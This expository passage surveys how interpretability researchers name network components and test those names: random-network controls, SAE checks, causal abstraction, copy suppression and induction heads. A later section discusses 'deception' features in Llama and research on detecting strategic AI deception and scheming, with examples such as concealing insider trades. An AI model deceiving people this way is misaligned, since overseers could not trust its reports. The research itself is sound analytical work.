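p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The trained network therefore has to beat all 20 copies to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

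They then tested probes on the trained BERT. For sentiment, the probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but the difference from random networks was not statistically significant at any layer. For parts of speech, that difference was significant at the middle layers, although it was much smaller than the advantage over guessing. So the test can reject some findings and keep others. With 1,000 sentences and 20 random copies, however, it could easily miss a modest effect, and the advantage for sentiment did grow in the later layers. This probe is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned a sentiment direction, but BERT may still have one.

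The idea of such a control dates back to at least 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to the network, could still look plausible. But the control is not yet routine. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists its absence among the pitfalls to check for when auditing a study.

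Méloux and colleagues call passing the test "a very low bar", because it shows that training made a difference but not that the researcher has described the difference correctly.

### Well-labelled features of random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a further control, they gave the trained models a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

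A Llama model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. It then scored each label by using it to judge whether marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for the control were close to chance.

This can happen even when the labels are correct. If a feature of a random network is active only on the word "coffee", "the word coffee" is a good label for it. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, at every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, a difference that the label scores do not measure. One would expect this wider variety if those features represented something more abstract.

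Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not establish that autoencoders find anything in trained models beyond what random ones contain. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the small models than in the large ones, and earlier work on single-layer transformers had found a clear difference. A label score is therefore fair evidence for an activation claim, but it can't show that the feature takes part in anything the model learned.

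Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. On real activations, these autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts by changing features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

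One of the baselines is only partly random, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction of length one can meet this limit and still have a learned part of length 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which may be enough to pick out a concept. The comparison still counts against treating high scores as proof that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

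### Any algorithm in any network

The methods in the last few examples only observe a system. Interventions are supposed to be safer, and the most demanding way to use them is called causal abstraction. A researcher writes down an algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if changing a part always has the same effect on the network's answer as changing the matching variable has on the algorithm's answer. DAS, which searches for a direction to patch, is one way to find the parts.

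Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested this standard on the IOI task with an algorithm that has a single inner variable. The variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave it to") or ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave it to"). The algorithm outputs the second name (John) for ABAB and the first name (Mary) for ABBA.

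The test adds a conversion step to activation patching. The researchers first use a reversible function to turn a layer's activations into new coordinates, and they assign some of these to the algorithm's variable. They patch only those coordinates, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the same change to its variable.

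DAS normally allows only linear functions for the conversion, which amount to rotating the axes, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The most important are that different inputs never produce identical activations, that every layer can still lead to every answer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Because each input produces different activations, a complicated enough function can in effect identify the input and arrange the coordinates to produce whatever answer the algorithm requires, in which case the "variable" is in the researcher's function rather than in the network.

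This also happened in practice, even in networks that could not do the task. With a small neural network as the conversion function, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm to randomly initialised Pythia models with 100% accuracy. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model begins to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the match was nearly perfect from the start of training. With linear functions, the accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

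Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements any computation. They reply that a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much, and that a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs.

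They illustrate this with a child who sees two pairs of pictures and says whether both pairs match or both differ. Suppose the child succeeds with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the two results, the same procedure should work with arrows in place of the faces. A child who fails with arrows was probably doing something narrower. By this standard the matches in the random networks are poor explanations, because when Sutter and colleagues tested a conversion function on names they had not used to train it, its accuracy was low.

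The reply successfully defends causal abstraction as a method, but it concedes that a perfect score can be worthless. Restricting the search to linear functions helps, and Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks have done so. But linear functions are not completely safe, since Sutter and colleagues sometimes used them to get a match score higher than the model's accuracy on the task. A researcher who names a direction found by DAS should therefore report how well it works on new names or wordings, and how well the same search does on an untrained copy of the model.

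Naming a mechanism also requires locating it in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree exactly under interventions, where the network represents each variable can remain undetermined.

### When several explanations fit

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind could, in principle, determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn a few true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough that they could list and check every candidate explanation.

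In every test on a network whose workings were known, several explanations passed. More than one circuit reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in different ways. Several algorithms also matched the network under interventions, and the same algorithm could match different parts of it.

This affects how researchers name parts of a network. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". One researcher might name a part the "both detector" while another, with equally good evidence, names a part the "first-only detector". Redundancy causes a similar problem for circuits. If two routes through a network can each produce the answer, a circuit containing either one alone passes the usual test.

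In the dead salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues argue that most of the field's problems stem from non-identifiability, meaning that many explanations fit the same data. The choice among them then depends on details such as the dataset or the search settings, so small changes produce different explanations. The chosen explanation may fail on new inputs, and with enough candidates, some will fit by chance. Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. If several explanations then do equally well, researchers should report that uncertainty instead of picking one.

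New kinds of experiment can also narrow the choice. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Holding a magnet nearby will distinguish them, though looking at them or weighing them never will. Wang and colleagues narrowed the choice for the S-Inhibition Heads in this way, by building sentences that separated a name from its position.

The evidence for non-identifiability is strongest in tiny networks, and it's hard to say how far it extends. A Boolean function of two variables has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Language models can be tested on endless inputs, but they have far more candidate explanations too. Non-identifiability also doesn't seem necessary to explain every false finding. The sentiment probe was misleading because researchers compared it with guessing, and a better comparison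 fixed this without identifying a unique explanation of BERT.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Random networks can expose false discoveries, but they can't show whether a method finds mechanisms that exist. To test that, researchers make networks that contain a known algorithm. Tracr, a tool by David Lindner and colleagues, compiles a short program, written in a language designed for the purpose, into the weights of a transformer. Each part of the program ends up in a known place, so researchers know the right names before they run an experiment.

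Compiled transformers differ from trained ones, and Rai and colleagues warn that results on them may not carry over to models trained in the ordinary way. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this difference by training networks to contain a chosen circuit. Before training, they match each variable of an algorithm to particular components. During training, they swap activations between inputs and reward the network when its answer changes as the algorithm's would. They also penalise any effect on the answer from components outside the circuit. The resulting networks keep the circuits of Tracr's programs but are more realistic than compiled ones, and one of the circuits is for IOI. Gupta and colleagues use these networks to evaluate automatic circuit-finding methods.

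Fixing the match before training avoids the main problem that Sutter and colleagues found, because nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the results. But the penalty on outside components also removes much of what makes ordinary models difficult to interpret, such as backup heads and heads that lower the right answer's score. A method could do well on a network whose other parts have no effect and still give wrong results on GPT-2.

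Korznikov and colleagues measured how well sparse autoencoders recover known directions from artificial data. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point by adding about 20 of them together in varying amounts. They trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. They counted a true direction as found if some learned feature had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 with it.

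| Type of autoencoder | Directions found when all are equally common | Directions found when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three types that failed still accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in the first setting, and all four types accounted for 71% in the second. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well even when almost all of its directions are wrong. When some directions were rarer than others, the autoencoders found almost only the most common ones. They may therefore miss a feature for deception, which is presumably rare in most text.

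The artificial data may be harder to decompose than real activations. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, so the 20 active directions interfere with each other more. But the artificial data were sparse sums of fixed directions, exactly as the theory behind autoencoders assumes, and real activations may not be. TopK's success in the easier setting also shows that the task was possible.

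Failures on known systems are more likely to carry over to ordinary models than successes are. If a method cannot find directions that are known to be present, in data made to suit it, there is little reason to trust it on Claude or Llama. If it succeeds, it may have relied on something ordinary models lack, such as the inactivity of everything outside the circuit. Planting a known mechanism in an existing language model, as Liu and Chen did with their hidden pathways, is a useful compromise because the method must then find the mechanism among all the model's other trained parts.

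## Three case histories of names that were revised or disputed

Nobody can look up the right name for a head in an ordinary language model, so a name that is wrong or too narrow lasts until someone proposes a rival account and finds an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small got its present name this way. Similar tests have narrowed what researchers claim when they call a head an "induction head". SAE features labelled "deception" have several rival accounts, but nobody seems to have run the experiments that would decide between them.

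### "Negative name movers" and "anti-induction heads"

In the indirect object task, where "Mary" is the right answer, head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. Wang and colleagues therefore called it a Negative Name Mover, along with head 11.10. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had described heads in other models that find an earlier occurrence of the current text, as induction heads do, but then make the token that came next less probable. Others call these anti-induction heads. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 behaves this way more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small.

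McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed that both behaviours come from one mechanism, which has nothing in particular to do with names or repeated sequences:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

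In the indirect object task, the Name Movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses it. In repeated random text, the induction heads predict the next token of the sequence, so the head suppresses that token. On these two tasks, the new account predicts the same behavior as the old names. But it also covers text such as "successfully stopped cocaine and", where the next word isn't a name and no sequence repeats. The model predicts "cocaine" again, head 10.7 suppresses that prediction, and the correct continuation is "alcohol".

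McDougall and colleagues looked for such cases in a large collection of web text similar to GPT-2's training data. They replaced the head's output with its average and sampled from the 5% of predictions that this changed most. In 80% of the sample, they could see all three steps. A word from the text was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

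### The weights of head 10.7

Examples from text might still share some feature that nobody noticed, so McDougall and colleagues also made predictions about the head's weights. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, it should do so for nearly every token in the vocabulary. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens, they calculated how the logits would change if the head attended to that token alone. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. By chance, this would happen for about one token in 5,000. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", which a model is unlikely to repeat just because they have occurred before.

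The account also predicts where the head attends. McDougall and colleagues gave the head an artificial input containing only the prediction of one token, and asked which token in the vocabulary would attract the most attention. For 95.7% of tokens, the predicted token attracted the most.

This second result might have another explanation. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score the tokens it predicts, so a head that only detects repeats of the *current* token might produce the same result. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the current token as the input instead of the predicted one, and the match was much weaker. For head 3.0, one of the Duplicate Token Heads, the current token gave the better match. This supports the name Wang and colleagues had given that head, whose weights they had not had time to check.

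These calculations are good evidence for a role claim because they cover almost the whole vocabulary and the mechanism could have failed either one. But they use idealised inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of the head's effect on real text the mechanism explains.

They designed an ablation that keeps copy suppression and removes everything else the head does. From each earlier token, it keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. It does this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that point, and replaces the rest with averages. The score is

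effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's whole direct effect removed)

where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the intact model. It is zero if nothing has changed. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the effect, and 88.1% in the hundredth of cases where removing the head mattered most.

### What the remaining 23% leaves open

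Some of the remaining quarter may also be copy suppression that the ablation is too crude to keep, so it does not show that a quarter of the head's effect comes from a second function. The token the head suppresses most is often closely related to the one it attends to, such as "prison" when the text contains "prisons". The ablation keeps only the effect on "prisons", so the effect on "prison" becomes part of the unexplained remainder. McDougall and colleagues think "semantic copy suppression" may be the better description.

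Other results suggest that 76.9% is generous. The same kind of ablation preserves more than half of the effect of many other late heads, even though they are not negative heads, so a score of 50% is evidently not hard to reach. Head 10.7 still scores highest. The figure also depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains only 45% when the measure is the absolute change in the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the right token) instead of KL divergence. It explains 82% of the net change in loss, because head 10.7 makes the right token less likely almost as often as it makes it more likely, and these effects largely cancel.

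The least understood part is what determines where the head attends. The ablation uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens it keeps. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the weights from the predicted tokens alone, they recovered just 25% of the effect. They raised this to 61% by letting related words count and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Something else in the residual stream therefore helps direct the head's attention, but they could not identify it.

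The name has nonetheless changed, and later work, including Rushing and Nanda's study of self-repair, treats these heads as examples of copy suppression. "Negative name mover" accurately described the head's effect on one task, but it suggested a specialisation that the head does not have. The new name describes what the head does but not why training produces it. Training may produce the head because it stops the model from being overconfident, since removing its direct effect is enough to make an overconfident model underconfident. It may instead form because earlier heads copy words too readily. McDougall and colleagues note that a head may form for one reason and be useful for another, so they do not call it a "calibration head".

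### Induction heads and learning from context

Researchers identify an induction head by where it attends. In the text A B C A B, it attends from the second B to C, the token after the first B, and predicts C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the induction head needs an earlier previous-token head to add information about B at C's position, which the induction head then uses to find C.

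To score a head, researchers usually give the model 50 random tokens twice in a row. They measure the head's attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy, and average the results to get a number between 0 and 1. The score measures only where the head attends, not what information it passes on.

Olsson and colleagues made the much larger claim that induction heads may be the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information from its prompt. They measured this ability by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In small models with attention but no MLPs, induction heads appeared abruptly during training, just as this difference grew sharply, and removing the heads reduced the difference. They considered this causal evidence, but called their evidence for larger models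 with MLPs only correlational.

One of their own results shows that the measure needs careful interpretation. Removing most *other* heads seemed to improve in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that many tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context, so when an ablation impairs the model's use of general knowledge, the context can improve its predictions more. Suppose a model's loss is 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.5 at the 500th, a difference of 0.5. If removing a head raises these losses to 4.4 and 3.7, the model is worse at both points, but the difference grows to 0.7.

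"In-context learning" now more commonly means few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a handful of examples, such as pairs of English and French words, and applies it to a new case. Many researchers came to regard induction heads as the key mechanism for this too. The rival candidates were function-vector heads, whose averaged outputs make up a function vector. Researchers find these heads by patching, with the same kind of scrambled prompts that Opiełka and colleagues used.

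### Which heads does few-shot learning need?

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the scores were related. In most models, a typical head of either kind scored higher than at least 90% of all heads on the other kind's score.

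Some heads score high for both induction and function vectors, which makes a simple ablation misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier studies had found. They then removed induction heads again but kept any that were also in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot. The heads that scored high on both measures had apparently caused most of the drop in the first ablation.

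The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference between early and late losses. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did. The two sets of heads therefore form a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty between the tasks cannot explain.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them for their effect on few-shot tasks but select induction heads for their attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by choosing the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others. But a head that affects some few-shot tasks is still more likely to affect others than a head chosen for its attention pattern. This advantage cannot explain why the induction heads mattered more on the other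 measure.

Model size is another reason the earlier work reached a different conclusion. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected few-shot accuracy about equally, and researchers had worked out the induction mechanism in small models.

### One kind of head can turn into the other

Yin and Steinhardt tracked attention heads in seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head made the opposite change. The name "induction head" would therefore have fit such a head early in training but not in the finished model.

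Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction is a stepping stone, a simple way to use context from which training develops a better one. This fits the rise in few-shot accuracy, which begins when induction heads appear and continues as function-vector heads develop. But some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The second conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. Heads that do little induction should then matter less, yet removing them does considerable damage. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first conjecture and suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training.

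Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, came close to that test from the opposite direction. They tried to strengthen induction heads by mixing short strings of random tokens, each followed by its own copy, into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. Induction scores rose, but few-shot performance did not reliably improve. Among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple few-shot tasks. Higher induction scores therefore did not mean that the heads played a larger role in few-shot learning. But removing the top induction heads still hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, especially in the models trained only on natural text. Some of those top heads may also have been function-vector heads.

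Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design and found the same dissociation. Two of the models relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did, even for few-shot tasks, although function-vector heads still mattered more on those tasks. One of the two started with four layers and grew by duplicating them during training, and the other ran some of its layers twice. In the model that grew, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

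The name "induction head" has survived because the attention pattern is real and easy to test. Researchers have had to narrow the accompanying claim about in-context learning. In larger models, induction heads help predict tokens late in a text, but there is much less evidence that they drive few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling the difference in loss the "token-loss difference" instead of the "in-context learning score", because using one term for both abilities had hidden the disagreement. Kapl and colleagues still use the old term but distinguish the two abilities.

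"Function-vector head" is not a perfect name either. Opiełka and colleagues found that the outputs of the leading heads contain the format of the examples as well as the function.

### Features labelled "deception"

The third name is a claim about a mental state. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Cameron Berg and colleagues used the interpretability company Goodfire's interface to find SAE features of Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona".

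The experimenters told the model to focus on its own focusing and to keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly. In each trial they steered two to four of the features together. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features, and in 16% when they amplified them.

Berg and colleagues argue that if the models' claims to be conscious were role-play, amplifying role-play should produce more of them, which is the opposite of what happened. They conclude that models may be role-playing when they *deny* being conscious. This argument treats the labels as role claims.

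One of the features is labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", so one would expect amplifying it to make the model hide that it is a machine. Instead, amplification made the model more likely to deny being conscious, and in typical denials it described itself as a program or a machine. Berg and colleagues could reply that the model is playing a role when it denies being conscious. A simpler explanation is that the label describes the texts on which the feature is active and is a poor guide to the feature's effect.

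### The controls

Berg and colleagues tried to rule out several other explanations. They repeated the steering after prompts about Roman history, after prompts about consciousness as a concept, and with no introductory prompt. The model never claimed to be conscious in these conditions, whichever way they steered. This counts against the idea that suppression just makes the model say "yes". But the model's denials may have been too firm for steering to change, while the self-referential prompt may have left it closer to switching its answer.

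They also steered the features while the model answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The model answered 44% of the questions truthfully under suppression and 20% under amplification. The difference appeared in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare, so the features affect more than talk about consciousness. However, this comparison does not show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual or amplification made it less truthful.

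Companies train chatbots to deny being conscious, so a third control tested whether suppressing the features weakened such training in general. If it did, suppression should also have made the model more willing to produce violent, sexual or other discouraged content. Scores for such content stayed at or near the bottom of a five-point scale under suppression. The largest change was in toxic content, which rose from 1.00 under suppression to 2.05 under amplification. If the explanation were right, the score would have been higher under suppression.

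Their published controls do not include random features steered with equal strength. Such controls can matter a lot, because random sets of attention heads sometimes steered a model strongly in Kadir and Sonntag's experiments.

### Three rival readings

Trained denial remains a serious alternative despite the third control. A model's refusal to write violent text and its denial of consciousness may come from different parts of its training, so weakening one need not weaken the other. In other open models, researchers have strengthened reports about internal states by removing the direction associated with refusals. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) warns that this method could also produce "more convincing but unfaithful self-reports". That experiment differed from Berg and colleagues', but its result makes it more plausible that refusal training also suppresses models' reports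 about themselves. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a partial effect of this kind and that answering the question requires models without such training.

The features might also control the model's general style. Suppressing them produced short answers such as "Yes. I am here. Now.", which continue the prompt's meditative tone, while amplifying them produced longer and more technical answers. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment, amplifying an "AI self-disclaimer" feature made Qwen talk like a contemplative philosopher, so a single feature can apparently move a model between these styles. A shift in style could also explain the change in factual accuracy if one style contains more careful statements than the other.

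Role-play is harder to rule out than Berg and colleagues' main argument suggests. They acknowledge that a model could produce first-person descriptions of experience by continuing patterns in human writing, without representing this as a performance, in which case features for role-play would not be involved. They also found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models give similar descriptions after the self-referential prompt, but the similarity does not exclude this explanation, since all three were presumably trained on many similar accounts of meditation.

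These readings predict different results in experiments that are practical to run.

| Experiment | If the features make the model deceive | If suppression weakens trained denial | If the features control style |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the self-referential prompt, ask "Are you breathing?" | With the features suppressed, the model says no | It may say yes, if the training also covered denials of having a body | It says yes |
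| Use a version of the model without training to deny consciousness | Suppression still raises claims of consciousness | Suppression has little effect | Suppression still raises the claims |
| Let the model profit from a false statement in some cases but not in others | Steering mainly changes the false statements that pay | Little change | Steering changes false statements whether or not they pay |

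The last experiment bears most directly on the name. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why with a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, but it never does so in order to mislead anyone. To detect deceit, one has to compare false denials of a trade, which protect a gain, with false confessions to one, which protect nothing. In two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without a deceptive mechanism, while in other cases the model's preference depended on what the other party knew. Shkolnikov also points out that changing how truthful a model's answers are does not show that it preferred the false ones because they mislead. The TruthfulQA result leaves that question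 open.

Nobody seems to have published these tests for the features in Llama, or a replication or direct rebuttal of the steering result.

### Why deception is hard to establish

Testing a "deception" feature requires cases of known deception and known honesty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such cases. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs needs some idea of what the other players believe, but a stick insect can mislead birds, and an opossum can play dead when threatened, without any idea of what the other animal believes. A model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, although a transcript of its answers would look like lying.

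Researchers often get clearer examples of deception by putting a model in a story where it makes sense, but then it is unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or following an instruction to play a character. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so a model that contradicts itself across conversations may be sincere each time, to the extent that a model can be sincere.

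With animals, observers can usually guess the motive. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden probably wanted to play, and observers can test whether it gives up when its owner looks sceptical. Nobody knows what goals, if any, to attribute to a language model. In a plain conversation, the model also takes no action that could contradict its words. Smith and colleagues suggest that studying agents, which act as well as talk, might help, but they warn that apparent deception is often at least as hard to label correctly there.

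They also question whether a "deception feature" has to exist. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect them, even though the program chooses every move by the same general search and has no representation of discovered attacks. Similarly, a model could deceive people without having any single feature that is active whenever it does.

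*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with the attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings, but she might equally have been signing about the water and then the bird. Such anecdotes accumulated until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim had used his longest "sentence", of sixteen signs, to beg for an orange.

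Summerfield and colleagues blame hype, researchers' attachment to their hypothesis, missing controls, and above all the failure to state what a more mundane explanation would predict. They ask AI researchers to avoid mental-state words that the evidence does not warrant. They think the risk of scheming is serious and therefore deserves better evidence. The comparison with ape research fits the "deception" features mainly in that people are less likely to consider a mundane explanation because of the name. If the features simply make disclaimers more likely, that would explain much of the result. But Llama's features are far easier to study than an ape, and a control with random features would take little work.

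As with "fear circuits", part of the difficulty is the word "deception", which implies a belief and an intention as well as an effect. Beliefs and intentions, if a model has any, belong to the whole model. A feature might contribute to deception, detect it or merely respond to stories about it, and the label "deception" fits all three.

The name is still in use, and its meaning tends to broaden. Berg and colleagues first call the features "deception- and roleplay-related" and later suggest that they belong to a "domain-general honesty axis". They also warn that training models not to report experiences could teach them that describing their own states is deceit. An online overview, *the state of ai consciousness research*, says that amplifying the features makes the model more willing to deceive, a claim the experiment would have to establish. The results so far support a narrower description.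 When the features are suppressed rather than amplified, Llama 3.3 70B claims to be conscious far more often after a self-referential prompt and answers TruthfulQA questions more accurately.

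## Audits of published names and the tests a name should pass

Head 10.7 got a better name because several teams kept studying it. Most published names never receive that much attention, so two recent audits examined many studies at once. In one, coders looked for the assumptions behind causal claims. In the other, an AI agent worked out from scratch what the components of six published circuits do.

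### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification". Validation shows what changed when researchers intervened, while identification explains why that change points to one mechanism rather than another. If researchers patch a direction and the model's answer changes as they predicted, the result validates their account. It identifies the mechanism only if the patch did not work through a dormant pathway, and the patch to the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small may have worked through one. The absence of such a pathway is an identification assumption.

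Lin and Liu first chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, including Wang and colleagues' IOI study and Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude. A single coder searched the main texts and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six papers partly discussed these assumptions, and four did not discuss them at all. In eight of the ten, a validation measure at least partly replaced a statement of assumptions. The other two were critiques of the methods themselves.

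In a second audit, two coders independently assessed 30 papers and also found no section on identification assumptions. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract, field, venue and year, and an abstract seldom shows which sections a paper contains. The result from the ten full texts is therefore better evidence, although Lin and Liu chose those ten deliberately and do not treat them as representative.

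The coders also disagreed often. When they judged how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same code to 57% of the papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Kappa was 0.43 for whether validation had replaced identification, and either 19 or 26 papers had that fault, depending on how disagreements were settled. Lin and Liu think the low agreement supports their case, since coders would agree more if researchers stated their assumptions clearly. That may be so, but the coders might also have agreed more if they had read the full papers.

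An audit of disclosure does not measure the quality of the evidence for a name, so a paper can fail the audit and still support its names well. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test in the IOI study, but the copying test that Wang and colleagues ran in that study could easily have shown that the Name Movers do not copy names. The conditions Wang and colleagues left unstated were more general, for example that their circuit contains every route to the answer and that patching does not switch on a parallel one.

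In a larger pilot study, reported in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. A reader could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports, often because of a verb such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable. The proportion depends on how strictly one reads the verbs.

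### An agent's names and the experts' names

Haklay and colleagues audited six circuits with a total of 143 components, in models ranging from GPT-2 Small to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Their agent could view attention patterns, patch activations and convert a component's output into token probabilities. It used these tools about 14 times per component and then wrote a description. GPT-5 matched each description to one of the published descriptions of that circuit's components.

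The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but this way of grading is lenient because GPT-5 had to choose from a short list. For the circuit that completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the list had two entries, so a random choice would be right half the time. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well as the agent.

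Haklay and colleagues also mixed scrambled data into the experimental results for the IOI circuit. The agent's accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the data was scrambled. Either enough of the real pattern survived, or the agent's underlying model was partly relying on its memory of the published circuit. An agent's agreement with a published name is therefore only weak evidence for that name.

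The disagreements were more informative. In Llama, several "value fetcher" heads, which supposedly retrieve the object in a named box, did not consistently do so. In Pythia-160M, the agent did not consistently find the expected attention pattern in head 2.6, which earlier work had described as a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 50%.

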